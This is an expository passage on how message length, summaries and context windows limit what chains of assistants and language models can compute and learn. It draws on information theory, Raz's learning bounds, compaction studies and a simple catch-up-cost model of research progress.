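A message can also lose information by giving a conclusion instead of the evidence. In another of Chu and Shen's examples, one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type the shop sent. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly puts the chance of a match at 50%, and they learn nothing by exchanging these estimates. If they exchange the connector types instead, they learn whether the two match. In a fuller version of this task, combining the agents' estimates gave 44 correct answers out of 60, while passing on the facts gave all 60.

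### More steps cannot restore what a message left out

The data processing inequality is the general rule behind these losses. The mutual information I(X; M) is the number of bits of uncertainty about X that disappear when someone learns M. If M₂ depends on X only through M₁, then

I(X; M₂) ≤ I(X; M₁)

When only the first assistant sees X, every later message depends on X only through the one before it. The last message therefore contains no more information about X than the first, which contains at most s bits. This holds for any number of steps and any step budget. A clock doesn't help, because the step numbers contain no information about X. Mistakes reduce the information further. If each assistant miscopies a single bit 1% of the time, the bit is right with probability (1 + 0.98<sup>T</sup>)/2 after T copies, or about 57% for T = 100.

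The inequality doesn't limit chains that can re-read the input. In these chains, M₂ = f(X, M₁), so X affects the second message directly as well as through the first, and the condition for the inequality fails. In Cai and Furst's five-value chains, no message contains more than about 2.3 bits about the input, but the last message still gives the right answer because each assistant re-reads the input.

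A message can also save its reader work without adding information. The number 8,051 determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, so a note with "83" on it adds no information for someone who already has the number, but it saves that person a search. Mutual information does not measure this saving, because a fact counts as known once the data determine it, however long the calculation would take. When assistants can reread the input, the results of such work are the main thing they have to pass on.

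*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) uses the data processing inequality to explain why one model often does at least as well as several with the same total token budget. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in the single model's context, and M a summary of C passed to another model. Then I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M), and the best possible guess from C is at least as good as the best from M.

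However, real models may fall far short of the best possible guess. *PACE* (2026) points out that the argument requires a single model whose reasoning doesn't get worse as its context grows. The argument also doesn't cover an assistant that has both the original problem and a predecessor's message, since that assistant isn't limited to M.

### Learning from examples that nobody can revisit

In the index problem, only one assistant sees the input. In *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory*, Raz (2016) proved a limit for chains in which every assistant sees new input.

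A panel has n switches and a lamp. Hidden wires connect some switches to the lamp, and flipping a connected switch always toggles the lamp. With every switch off, the lamp is off. Each assistant sees one random setting of the switches and whether the lamp is on, then leaves. The chain has to work out which switches are connected.

Theorists call this task parity learning. The unknown x is a string of n bits, with a 1 for each connected switch. A sample is a pair (a, b), where a is a random setting of the switches and

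b = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a<sub>n</sub>x<sub>n</sub> (mod 2)

so b is 1 when an odd number of connected switches are on. Suppose that there are three switches, and that the settings 110, 011 and 111 give 1, 1 and 0. The first and third settings differ only in switch 3, and the lamp changed, so x₃ = 1. The second sample then gives x₂ = 0, and the first gives x₁ = 1.

The same method, Gaussian elimination, works for any n and usually needs only a few more than n samples, but the messages have to hold many equations. Raz describes a version with shorter messages. After k useful samples, the assistants can rewrite their equations so that each one gives a different switch in terms of the n − k switches they haven't yet solved for. The message then needs about k(n − k) bits, which peaks at n²/4 halfway through. For 100 switches, that is about 2,500 bits, or roughly 300 typed characters.

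A chain with much shorter messages can try one candidate for x at a time. The message holds the candidate and a small counter, and each assistant checks the candidate against a new sample. A wrong candidate fails each check half the time, so it usually lasts only a couple of samples. But there are 2<sup>n</sup> candidates, so for 100 switches the chain would need about 10<sup>30</sup> assistants.

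Raz proved that no method can find x with both little memory and few samples. For any constant c below 1/20, there is some α > 0 such that a learner with at most cn² bits of memory and at most 2<sup>αn</sup> samples finds x with a probability of at most order 2<sup>−αn</sup>. In particular, a learner with less than n²/25 bits of memory, which is 400 bits for 100 switches, needs exponentially many samples. The theorem doesn't give a value for α, so we can't use it to calculate how many samples a particular panel would take.

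### Why random samples rarely lead to knowledge

Raz represents the learner by a diagram with one layer for each time step. The points in a layer are the possible contents of the memory at that step. Because each step has its own layer, the theorem also applies to assistants with a clock. The diagram does not limit the computation between layers, so the theorem covers assistants of any ability, provided that each sees only one sample.

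The central argument is simplest if every message is a list of equations about x. Suppose there are 100 switches, 400-bit messages and a million samples, and choose as the target one possible message that contains 20 independent equations. To reach the target, the chain has to acquire these equations one by one. A new sample helps only if it combines with equations in the current message to give another of the target's equations, or a combination of them. At most 2<sup>40</sup> of the 2<sup>100</sup> possible settings do this, so each sample helps with probability at most 2<sup>−60</sup>.

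This has to happen 20 times. For any given 20 samples, the probability that they all help is at most 2<sup>−1200</sup>. There are fewer than 2<sup>400</sup> ways to choose 20 samples out of a million, so the chain reaches the target message with probability at most 2<sup>−800</sup>. The chain has at most 2<sup>400</sup> possible messages at each of about 2<sup>20</sup> moments, so the probability that it ever reaches any message with 20 independent equations is at most 2<sup>420</sup> × 2<sup>−800</sup> = 2<sup>−380</sup>. With fewer than 20 equations, more than 2<sup>80</sup> wirings remain possible, and the chain can do little better than guess.

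A real message can be something other than a list of equations, such as the guess that has survived so far in the search through candidates. The hard part of Raz's proof shows that messages made of equations can simulate any others, but this multiplies the number of possible messages by 2 to a power of order n². This step is very wasteful, which helps explain why the proved threshold of n²/25 is so far below the n²/4 of the economical method.

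### The bandwidth objection for learning from experience

Raz's theorem proves a form of the bandwidth objection for one kind of learning from experience. If each assistant sees one example and the messages are too short, a chain of any practical length fails once n is large. For 100 switches, the threshold is 400 bits, four times the length of the answer. The assistants could easily pass on the answer, but they can't pass on enough of the evidence to find it. This is an exact case of the "wide" state that a commenter worried about in 2018. It also resembles Wei Dai's example of a translator who learned a skill from many examples and can't write it down.

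Parity learning is an unusually hard case, though, because partial information can be useless. Someone who knows the positions of 99 of the 100 switches can't predict the lamp better than chance if the last switch is wired to it and its position is unknown. Many other things learned from experience fit in a short message. To estimate an average, for instance, a chain needs to pass on only a running total and a count. Parity's memory requirement is also modest in absolute terms, since a 300-character note is enough for 100 switches.

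The difficulty disappears if the samples stay on a shared sheet, because one assistant with polynomial time can then solve all the equations alone. In the theorem's setting, a learner can always get another sample as good as an old one, but can't look at the old one again. Raz contrasts the theorem with what was known about inputs that can be reread, where nobody had proved even a quadratic lower bound on time for a yes-or-no question, however small the memory.

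*Extractor-Based Time-Space Lower Bounds for Learning*, a later paper by Garg, Raz and Tal, extends the theorem well beyond parities. It considers a table with a row for each possible example and a column for each hypothesis, where every entry is 1 or −1. Suppose the two values are almost equally common in every large part of the table, meaning that any part with at least a fraction 2<sup>−k</sup> of the rows and 2<sup>−ℓ</sup> of the columns has a bias of at most 2<sup>−r</sup>. Learning then requires either memory of order kℓ or a number of samples exponential in r. This result applies to tasks such as learning decision trees and low-degree polynomials. *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Learning from Small Test Spaces* (2017) also covers low-degree polynomials.

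*Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (Lyu, Tal and colleagues, 2023) considers a learner that goes through the same samples several times in the same order. For any fixed number of passes, parity learning still needs memory of order n² or exponentially many samples. The paper's general bound for q passes is weaker by a factor proportional to 100 to the power 3<sup>q</sup>, which is 10<sup>54</sup> for three passes, so it shows how the requirements grow but gives no useful limit at realistic sizes. More passes do eventually help, since a method with q passes can use memory of order n²/log q. With about n<sup>log n</sup> passes, Barrington's construction reduces the memory to order n.

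A related paper, *Exponential memory/query-complexity tradeoffs in high-accuracy feasibility problems* (2026), concerns learners that search for a point satisfying hidden constraints by querying one point at a time.

### Attention as a limited form of re-reading

Both situations partly apply to language models. Most are transformers, which perform a calculation at each token and can look back at earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. The calculation at a token can't depend on later tokens. If a question follows a long document, the model's processing of the document can't depend on the question, but the model can still look back at parts of the document afterwards.

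Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transmission*, turn this into a communication problem called the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO). They cut the input into a prefix and a suffix, and the method must work wherever the cut falls. The part of the model that gives the answer receives the suffix, an *a*-bit summary computed from the prefix alone, and *b* tokens from the prefix. Attention uses the suffix to select these tokens, evaluating each one separately. Both sides may do unlimited computation. A problem is easy in this model if fixed values of *a* and *b* are enough for inputs of every length.

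The index problem is easy because attention can fetch the queried token. A summary alone would need n bits. Checking whether two lists of bits are identical takes one bit and one token, since attention can search for a position where they differ. Checking whether any earlier number and the last one sum to zero is also easy.

Other simple questions are hard. Deciding whether a list has more 1s than 0s requires a summary of about log₂ n bits to hold a count, and even fetching n<sup>0.99</sup> tokens doesn't reduce this to a constant. Deciding whether *two* earlier numbers add up to zero with the last requires a summary of at least order n/b bits. Deciding whether a path connects two points in a network with m links requires either a summary of at least order m<sup>1/3</sup> log m bits or attention that can fetch at least order m<sup>1/3</sup> tokens.

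The hardness proofs extend the argument for the index problem. Decoy tokens in the prefix use up the attention budget. If the summary is too short, two prefixes with the same decoys must have the same summary, even though some suffix requires a different answer for each.

However, Schnabel and colleagues prove that if the model writes out intermediate steps, two bits and three tokens are enough for any problem that a Turing machine can solve. The model writes out the machine's whole tape after every step, so each new symbol depends on only a few symbols of the previous copy. As in the PSPACE chains, the number of steps may be enormous, but here all earlier copies remain available.

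They tested larger and smaller versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 on lists and networks of sizes 6, 50, 100 and 200, with 100 examples of each. Without intermediate steps, most models did well on the easy problems at every size, but at size 200 none did better than guessing on the three main hard problems. Allowing up to 250 words of reasoning helped a little on smaller inputs. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did very well with no limit on reasoning, sometimes using more than 10,000 tokens. The same pattern appeared with hotel reviews, where models found a single negative review much more reliably than they judged whether most reviews were positive.

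These results fit the theory, but they don't show that limited bandwidth caused the failures. Models also did poorly at checking whether two sets, written as strings of bits, share a member, although this problem is easy in the theory. A version of the task with lists of numbers suggests that they had trouble matching positions. Schnabel and colleagues don't know why the models' effective bandwidth would be so small.

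For newer models, the main effect is longer reasoning. In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) prove that if a and b stay fixed, the number of reasoning tokens needed for the three main hard problems grows at least in proportion to input size. GPT-5.2's token use grew roughly in line with this bound, Gemini 2.5 Pro used more tokens, and performance fell substantially when the token budget was too small.

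Tomlinson and colleagues also found a loophole. If the input appears twice in full, a single bit is enough for any problem, because one side of every cut contains a complete copy. That side has unlimited computation, so it can work out the answer and send it across if necessary. This is the extreme case of the advantage of a re-readable input, and they add a restriction to the model to close the loophole.

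### Dividing an input among several agents

Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, divide an input of length N equally among w transformers, which then exchange messages of one token each. Agents can answer later questions about their own parts, unlike the departed members of a chain. The paper measures the total number of tokens, the longest sequence of tokens that must follow one another, and the number of messages. The table gives their results for three tasks, up to constant factors:

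| Task | Total work | Waiting time | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: find the value that goes with a given key | w | constant | constant |
| State tracking: combine N operations in order | N | N/w + log w | w |
| k-hop reasoning: follow k facts, each leading to the next | wk | k | k |

In recall, every agent knows the key, and only the agent whose part of the input contains it needs to report the value. One state tracking task is to determine whether a string has an odd number of 1s. Every agent's part affects the answer, so each has to send something, but the agents can work at the same time and combine their results in pairs. For example, 100 agents with 10,000 bits each could answer in roughly the time it takes to process 10,000 bits instead of a million.

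Extra agents don't reduce the waiting time for k-hop reasoning. To find the boss of George's friend, someone must first identify the friend. A manager announces one question at a time, and whichever agent has the fact replies. The proof that this takes on the order of k messages uses a known result about combining a list of k permutations of five objects. In that result, two people hold alternate permutations from the list and want to combine them all.

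A chain can also do recall and state tracking with short messages, although it can't save time by working in parallel. For k-hop reasoning, the order of the assistants matters. Suppose the question is who is the boss of Alice's friend, and the first assistant sees only who is whose boss, while the second sees only who is whose friend. The first can't know whose boss will matter, so its message has to cover everyone's, as in the index problem. If the assistants are swapped, the message only needs to contain the friend's name.

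Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also prove two general limits. Dividing a task never reduces the total work by more than a constant factor. If a constant number of messages is enough no matter how many agents share the input, a single agent can solve the task with a constant number of tokens.

The tests of these methods mainly used Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, normally with 100 runs per setting. The baseline was a vote among eight agents that each saw the whole input. On recall, with inputs of 16 to 2,048 pairs, voting did about as well on shorter inputs, but divided reading gained an advantage as the inputs grew. In a separate test, the smaller model had to find one sentence in a collection of essays. Voting got worse with longer texts, while agents that each read a 2,000-word piece did not.

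For state tracking, the models judged whether strings of 16 to 512 bits had an odd number of 1s. Combining the agents' results in a tree, four at a time, consistently beat voting. If each call is wrong with probability ε, a tree that makes M calls gives the wrong answer with probability (1 − (1 − 2ε)<sup>M</sup>)/2, because mistakes cancel in pairs. A 256-bit string takes 85 calls, so the final answer is wrong 41% of the time if the error rate per call is 1%, and 8% of the time if it is 0.1%.

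The k-hop test used 100, 200 or 500 facts about people's relationships, with 20 facts per agent and questions that required following chains of 4 to 20 facts. It also included EXAONE 3.5, a model with 32 billion parameters. Asking one question at a time generally did better than voting, particularly on longer chains, though voting sometimes did better on chains of four facts. In all these tests, the researchers programmed the pattern of communication in advance and wrote prompts telling each agent what to do. The results show that language models can follow an efficient plan for sharing information, but not whether they could devise one.

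### What message length limits in each case

The table combines these results with those of the earlier sections. For re-readable inputs, it assumes deterministic assistants with polynomial time.

| What assistants can see | Clock | What message length limits |
|---|---|---|
| Re-readable input | yes | Speed at most: five possible messages are enough for every problem in PSPACE, but short messages make tasks such as sorting slower |
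| Re-readable input | no | The number of useful steps, which is at most about 2<sup>s</sup>: messages of order log n bits keep the chain within P, and polynomial-length messages allow all of PSPACE |
| Material that only one assistant sees, with a question later | yes | What later assistants can know: the index problem takes at least (1 − H(ε))n bits, however long the chain |
| Material that only one assistant sees, with a question later | no | The same, and the message must also hold any step count the assistants need |
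| A new random example for each assistant | yes or no | What the chain can learn in a practical time: learning parities takes messages of order n² bits or exponentially many assistants |

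## Proofs about language models that continue from a summary or a sliding window

A language model's context window is the limited amount of text it can read at a time. Each token the model writes takes up room in the window. When a long job fills the window, the program running the model has to select what the model will see next. The program can ask for a summary and continue from that, which developers call compaction. It can slide the window, dropping the oldest token whenever a new one comes in. Or it can store text outside the window for the model to fetch later.

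Summaries and sliding windows both turn the model into a chain of assistants. With summaries, each assistant does one window's worth of work, and the message it passes on is the summary. With a sliding window, each assistant generates one token, and the message is the text still in the window. Outside storage adds a tape like the one Turing's worker had, which a plain chain lacks.

Agents, programs that use a model to carry out long tasks, mostly rely on summaries. They usually keep the full record on disk, but rereading it is slow and expensive. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Context Compaction Theory* that a fresh 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token history would cost $13 with Claude Fable 5 and take at least 26 minutes. Agents therefore build each summary from the previous one, and anything a summary leaves out is missing from later steps.

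### The window as a memory

Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, proved an exact rule for sliding windows. They consider a transformer whose number of parameters, and number of bits per parameter, stay the same for inputs of every length. If its window has length of order s(n), where s(n) is at least n, it can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with memory of order s(n):

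WINDOW[s(n)] = SPACE[s(n)]

The model may write any number of tokens before it answers, but each token can depend only on the last s(n) tokens. The input starts in the window, so it counts as memory here, whereas the wedding sheet did not. Models with polynomial-length windows solve exactly the problems in PSPACE, the same class as chains with polynomial-length messages.

One direction of the proof is the same simulation as for chains, with the latest s(n) tokens in place of the message.

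For the other direction, Li and Wang treat the window as a queue, in which symbols leave at the front and join at the back. A machine with a queue can do anything that a Turing machine can, because it can keep the tape's contents circulating. For example, suppose that a window holds the number 11 in binary with the lowest digit first, as 1 1 0 1, and that the machine is to add 1:

| Window, oldest digit first | State | Digit read | Digit written |
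|---|---|---|---|
| 1 1 0 1 | carry | 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 1 0 | carry | 1 | 0 |
| 0 1 0 0 | carry | 0 | 1 |
| 1 0 0 1 | no carry | 1 | 1 |

The window now contains 0 0 1 1, which is 12. In Li and Wang's construction, which needs only a single layer with one attention head, each token records a symbol and the machine's state. Attention picks out the symbol in the oldest token and the state in the newest, and a small network then looks up what to write next.

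The simulation is slow because a queue moves in only one direction. Each time the Turing machine steps left, the queue has to rotate almost all the way round. A run of t steps with s squares of memory therefore takes about t × s tokens. A million steps with 1,000 squares would take about a billion tokens.

In a second paper, *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2025), Li and Wang reduced the slowdown from a factor of s to s<sup>c</sup>, where c can be as small as desired if the model has enough layers and attention heads. They use several queues of increasing size, of which the smallest holds the symbols near the machine's current position and the larger ones rarely have to move. If the number of layers times the number of heads is 6,000, which they consider typical of large models, c is 0.002 for a machine with two tapes. The factor s<sup>c</sup> is then less than 2 for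 any realistic window, ignoring constant factors.

### When to summarize

Models that write out their reasoning normally keep all of it in the window, which then has to be as long as the whole computation. With a window of polynomial length, such a model can solve only problems in P. *PENCIL* (Yang, Srebro and colleagues, 2025) lets the model mark where a piece of reasoning starts and where its answer starts and ends. Once the answer is complete, the program deletes the reasoning and keeps the answer. One piece can contain others, so a model searching through the values of a formula's variables can delete its work on each branch once it has the result. For quantified formulas with ten variables, the most text the window had to hold at once fell from 151,661 tokens to 649.

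Yang and colleagues also proved that a model can simulate a machine with t steps and s squares of memory in about t tokens, with a window of order s. The timing of the summaries makes this possible. If a full summary of the machine's configuration takes 1,000 tokens, a model that summarizes after every step writes 1,000 tokens of summary for each token of progress. A model that waits until its text is twice as long as a summary does about 1,000 tokens of new work per summary, so summarizing only doubles the total. Waiting longer would save few additional tokens and require a longer window.

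Their proof needs numerical precision that grows slowly with the problem, but real models round their numbers to 16 bits or fewer. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) obtained the same bounds with heavy rounding, if the model's depth and width grow with the logarithm of the memory. They estimate that a common 16-bit format is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10<sup>38</sup> tokens.

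Erasing text may also help a model learn the right method. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, point out that a model that sees its whole record can learn a shortcut, such as copying an earlier number that always equalled the answer in training. The shortcut fails on new problems where the two numbers differ. Erasing the earlier text keeps the model from learning the shortcut, because it then sees only the current sub-task.

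### One fixed model for inputs of every length

A deployed model's window length stays fixed however long the input is. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, therefore study a system with three fixed parts: a transformer, a rule for choosing the next token from its output, and a context manager that selects what goes into the transformer's window. They ask what this same system can do as the input grows without limit.

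With summaries, the context manager first fills the window with the beginning of the input. The model replaces this text with a summary, the manager adds more of the input, and the process repeats. All the information the system keeps about what it has already read is in a window of N tokens, so a Turing machine can simulate the system with a constant amount of memory, regardless of the input's length.

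Machines with constant memory recognise only regular languages. They can tell whether a string has an odd number of 1s, which takes one bit of memory. But when inputs can be any length, they can't check whether two strings are identical, whether a string reads the same backwards, or whether a sum is correct.

This is compatible with Cai and Furst's result that chains can solve every problem in PSPACE with five possible messages. Their assistants can re-read the entire input, and both the time they have and the step number they receive grow with the input's length. In Cui and colleagues' system, none of these resources grows.

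The system is more powerful if the context manager keeps text outside the window in a queue. At each step, it shows the model the first N tokens of the text, deletes the first one and adds the model's new token to the end. The text keeps its original length n, and Cui and colleagues prove that the system has exactly the power of a Turing machine with memory proportional to n. A window of two tokens is enough. Their proof uses a construction from *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024). In that paper, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini also showed that the system gains the full power of a Turing machine if the model may sometimes write two tokens for each one deleted, because the text can then grow as long as the computation needs.

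This is the same kind of queue as in Li and Wang's proof, except that most of it is outside the window. An ordinary sliding window keeps only the most recent tokens. If its length is fixed, the model has only constant memory, and *Computability of Agentic Systems* (2026) likewise proves that a model with a finite context is equivalent to a finite-state machine.

Outside storage that the model can both read and rewrite also gives full Turing power. Cui and colleagues note that such results can be trivial, because a system whose context manager can run Python programs can compute anything even if the model contributes nothing. They therefore allow their context managers only simple operations, such as moving tokens along a queue. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that fixed transformers with a memory and simple tools reach full power.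 They also show that an unlimited window can't replace the memory and tools, because a fixed transformer with finite precision can't do arithmetic on expressions of every length. Rounding eventually gives different positions the same code and turns small attention weights into zero.

| What the program keeps | Memory with one fixed model and window |
|---|---|
| A summary and the text written since | Constant |
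| The most recent tokens | Constant |
| A queue that gains one token for each one deleted | Proportional to the input |
| A queue that can grow | Unlimited |
| Storage that the model can read and rewrite | Unlimited |

### Why the two results are compatible

"Constant" in Li and Wang's title refers to the size of the model, while Cui and colleagues' result is about constant memory. In Li and Wang's theorem, the window grows with the input. The model's positional encoding, which marks how far back each token is, has to change with the window so that attention can still reach the oldest token. An explicit formula gives this change, and all the other parameters stay the same.

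Cui and colleagues regard this as a family of models, one for each input length, and object to calling it Turing-complete. They compare it to a family of circuits. If a machine can solve a problem in time T, a circuit with about T² gates can solve it for each input length, but no single circuit works for all lengths.

The comparison is a little harsh, since lengthening a window by a formula is more like adding memory to a computer than designing a new circuit. Still, users can't lengthen a deployed model's window in the middle of a job. The disagreement is only about what to call the result, because with a fixed-length window, Li and Wang's simulation by a Turing machine also uses only constant memory. For a job of known size, their theorem is more useful because it relates the window length to the memory the job requires.

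Better summaries can't get around this limit. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) proves that a model working from a single running text of length s can't solve problems that need more than order s memory, however the text is managed, and that summaries already reach this maximum. A system can exceed it by storing its unfinished text while the model works on a sub-task in a fresh window. If sub-tasks can contain further sub-tasks to any depth, the system can solve every problem that takes time 2<sup>O(s)</sup>. The stored texts correspond to the waiting people in the tree proof that led Hubinger to revise his rating of amplification.

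### How large the constant is

A token from a vocabulary of about 131,000 can carry up to 17 bits, so a window of 200,000 tokens can hold up to 3.4 million bits, or 425 kilobytes. Such a window has 2<sup>3,400,000</sup> possible contents, a number with more than a million digits.

A deterministic system with constant memory must eventually repeat itself, but this places no practical limit on the length of a run. Claude Fable 5 writes about 65 tokens a second, according to Tirmazi and colleagues. At that speed, a model running since the Big Bang would have written about 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> tokens. Four tokens can hold enough bits to give each of these a different number, and a 5,000-token summary can hold up to 85,000 bits. A readable summary holds much less than that maximum, since most sequences of tokens are gibberish, but still far more than this numbering needs.

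In the same strict sense, a laptop recognises only regular languages, because its memory is finite too. Fixed memory is a practical limit only for jobs that need more than the fixed amount, and many hard jobs don't. Evaluating a quantified formula by search takes about two bits of notes per variable, so the window could hold notes for 1.7 million variables if the formula could be reread, whereas plain search becomes impractical at around 80 variables.

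Brösamle and Eckstein's Sudoku experiments illustrate the same point. They trained a small model to search for solutions in segments of 512 tokens, with a summary between segments. It solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, which took between one and nine million tokens each. A hard puzzle needs a longer search than an easy one, but not a longer summary of the search's current state.

Memory runs out when the input is larger than the window and the model can't go back to it. Suppose a model reads two books of a million tokens each, one after the other, and must say whether they are identical. The first book can contain 17 million bits, five times what the window can hold, so by the same argument as for the index problem, the model will give a wrong answer for some pair. A randomly chosen checksum of a few dozen bits would catch nearly every difference, but it wouldn't help with a later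 question about page 212. If both books stay in files, the model can compare them page by page and only has to remember the page number.

Tirmazi and colleagues show exactly how long a summary must be for the model to answer any question from a given set with at most a given error rate. The shortest such summary is as long as the shortest message in the corresponding one-way communication problem, so bounds such as the one for the index problem apply directly to compaction.

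The paper also tests how close a real summary comes to the optimum. Anthropic's compaction service received a list of 15,000 items and was told that later questions would only be about whether an item was on the list. Answers based on its summary were close to random guessing, while a Bloom filter of the same size, a standard compact record of a set, made far fewer errors. A control experiment confirmed that the errors came from information lost in compaction, so this summary performed far worse than the theoretical limit allows.

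Omissions from a summary matter most when the omitted information exists nowhere else. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, a 2026 paper on long agent tasks, finds that an agent's progress usually survives compaction because the agent can re-read its files, but rules that appear only in the context can disappear. On one benchmark with three rules against cheating, the first summary dropped about one of them.

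### Universality without training

A model can carry out arbitrary computations one step at a time if it can apply a fixed set of simple rules. Schuurmans and colleagues reduced a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, to 2,027 rules for a queue of symbols. Each rule reads the two symbols at the front, adds one or two at the back, and removes the first symbol from the front. The researchers then found a single prompt with which Gemini 1.5 Pro applied every rule correctly. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) does the same for Llama 4 with 1,857 rules.

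Lewandowski and colleagues then showed that networks with random weights can also apply all the rules. They trained only a code that translates the symbols into the network's inputs and its outputs back into symbols. In their view, training makes a language model easier to program but doesn't expand what it can compute. A random network can do the work of a human transistor in a chain that can run any program, but whoever writes the program has to supply all the ideas for solving the problem.

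## A simple model of progress per step: catching up, adding, handing over

The theorems in the earlier sections concern what a chain could compute if every assistant followed a suitable rule. The scientists in the 2018 dispute have no such rule, and each of them has to spend time understanding what earlier scientists found before adding to it. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how this can stop a chain from making progress.

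### The ceiling

Let k be the amount of earlier work, measured in the minutes it took to produce. An assistant with a step budget of B minutes spends c(k) minutes understanding that work, which is the catch-up cost, and w minutes writing the message. The rest of the time produces new work, so the per-step contribution is

B − c(k) − w

Suppose that the catch-up cost is proportional to the earlier work, so that c(k) = r·k. The contribution then falls to zero at

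k = (B − w)/r

and later assistants can add nothing, however many there are.

For example, let B be 10 minutes and w be 2, and suppose it takes a tenth as long to understand a piece of work as to produce it, so r = 0.1. The ceiling is then 80 minutes of work:

| Assistant | Earlier work | Catching up | Handing over | New work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 min | 0 min | 2 min | 8 min |
| 2nd | 8 min | 0.8 min | 2 min | 7.2 min |
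| 10th | 49 min | 4.9 min | 2 min | 3.1 min |
| 50th | 79.5 min | 7.95 min | 2 min | 3 seconds |

After T steps, the total is 80 × (1 − 0.9<sup>T</sup>) minutes. The first ten assistants produce about 52 minutes of work, and a million more would add less than 28.

The idea comes from Scott Alexander's story *Ars Longa, Vita Brevis* (2017), which the sceptical reader mentioned in the 2018 discussion. Its alchemists live for 70 years and learn ten times as fast as their predecessors made discoveries, so their art can never advance beyond 700 years' worth of research. The hundredth alchemist has about a day left for new work before dying. The guild therefore refuses to interrupt its studies for a few weeks to save a dying prince.

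The model also suggests where between a week and ten minutes a turn becomes too short, which the reader had left open. Suppose a scientist needs a day and a half, the middle of the reader's guess, to absorb a year's work (about 250 working days). Then r is 0.006. Scientists with five days each, who spend half a day on the handover, could accumulate up to 750 days of work. Scientists with ten minutes each would stop at about 22 hours of work. A chain can finish the year-long project only if each turn is longer than the day and a half of catching up plus the handover.

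### Raising the ceiling

A larger budget raises the ceiling more than proportionally, because the handover takes the same time as before. With 20 minutes instead of 10, the ceiling in the example goes from 80 minutes to 180.

Better teaching makes r smaller. In Alexander's story, editors rewrite each master's notes so that students learn twice as fast, which doubles the limit to 1,400 years. But the editors can rewrite only what they understand, so they run out of time too. In the example, an editor who receives 80 minutes of work needs eight of the ten minutes to read it, so editing has to begin well before the chain reaches its ceiling.

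Assistants can also edit as they go by spending longer on their messages. Suppose that doubling w halves r. The highest ceiling then comes from spending half the budget on the handover, which gives 5/0.04 = 125 minutes of work. Progress is slower at first, though, because each assistant has less time for new work. A chain with five-minute handovers overtakes one with two-minute handovers only at the 21st step, so the longer handovers help only if the chain runs at least that long.

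Some knowledge may not fit into notes at all. One character in the story knows Caesar's histories almost by heart but is not as good a general as Caesar. The alchemist explains that Caesar could see which lines of soldiers were about to break but could not put this skill into a book. Wei Dai's translator has the same difficulty.

The ceiling rises most if assistants can divide the work so that nobody has to read everything. Suppose a project has many separate parts, and each assistant reads a list of them, at six seconds per entry, then catches up on one part. With 40 parts, the list takes four minutes to read, which leaves four for catching up. Each part can then grow to 40 minutes of work and the whole project to 1,600 minutes, twenty times the original ceiling. More parts don't help, because reading the longer list leaves too little time for catching up.

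Nested lists do better. With ten entries per list, an assistant can find one of 10,000 parts by reading four lists, at a minute each. The ceiling is then 400,000 minutes, or more than three working years. Nested lists require either a long message or a shared file that assistants can open at the right place, and the work must divide into parts that people can do separately. According to the "wide state" objection, creative work may not divide this way.

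In general, the ceiling is the point where c(k) = B − w. If the catch-up cost levels off below B − w, there is no ceiling.

### Specialists and teams in real science

Scientific careers resemble the model because every scientist starts without knowledge and has only a few decades to work. The economist Benjamin Jones argued in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2008) that as knowledge grows, innovators either train for longer or learn a narrower area and rely on colleagues for the rest. He looked for both responses in 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999.

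The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Among people who first patented between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. Jones found birth dates for about 56,000 inventors on a public website, and he warns that these inventors aren't a random sample. He measured specialization by the chance that an inventor working alone would change technical field from one patent to the next, which fell by about 6% per decade.

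Jones also compared fields, measuring the depth of knowledge behind a patent by counting the patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on. In fields where this number was larger, teams were bigger and inventors changed field less often. But the age at first patent hardly varied, and was about 29 in 31 of 36 technical categories. Jones argues that people avoid fields that take longer to learn unless the rewards are higher, so training times even out and deeper fields split into narrower specialities. When there is more to catch up on, inventors seem to respond mainly by dividing the work.

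The most important discoveries also come later in life than they used to. In *Age and Great Invention*, Jones found that the average age at which Nobel Prize winners and great inventors did their noted work rose by about six years over the 20th century. They became less productive when young, and Jones found no gain after early middle age to make up for it.

These trends are consistent with a rising catch-up time, but they don't suggest that science is close to a ceiling. If the age at first patent kept rising by 0.66 years per decade, the increase would take more than 500 years to add up to a 35-year career.

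They may also have other causes. The essay *against the burden of knowledge* blames academic institutions that favour established researchers, add hurdles for newcomers and fund safe, labour-intensive projects. It also argues that new ideas can make old knowledge unnecessary. After Copernicus, astronomers no longer had to spend a lifetime learning Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles. Scientists can also use an electron microscope without being able to build one. A reader replied that Ptolemy is an extreme case, since students still learn Newton's mechanics, and that whoever replaces a theory must first master it to show why the new one is better. Like the essay, research by Esposito, summarised in UCLA Anderson Review, suggests that ideas lose value over time and that economists may overestimate how much newcomers have to learn. For a chain, k should therefore count only the earlier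 work that the next assistant still needs.

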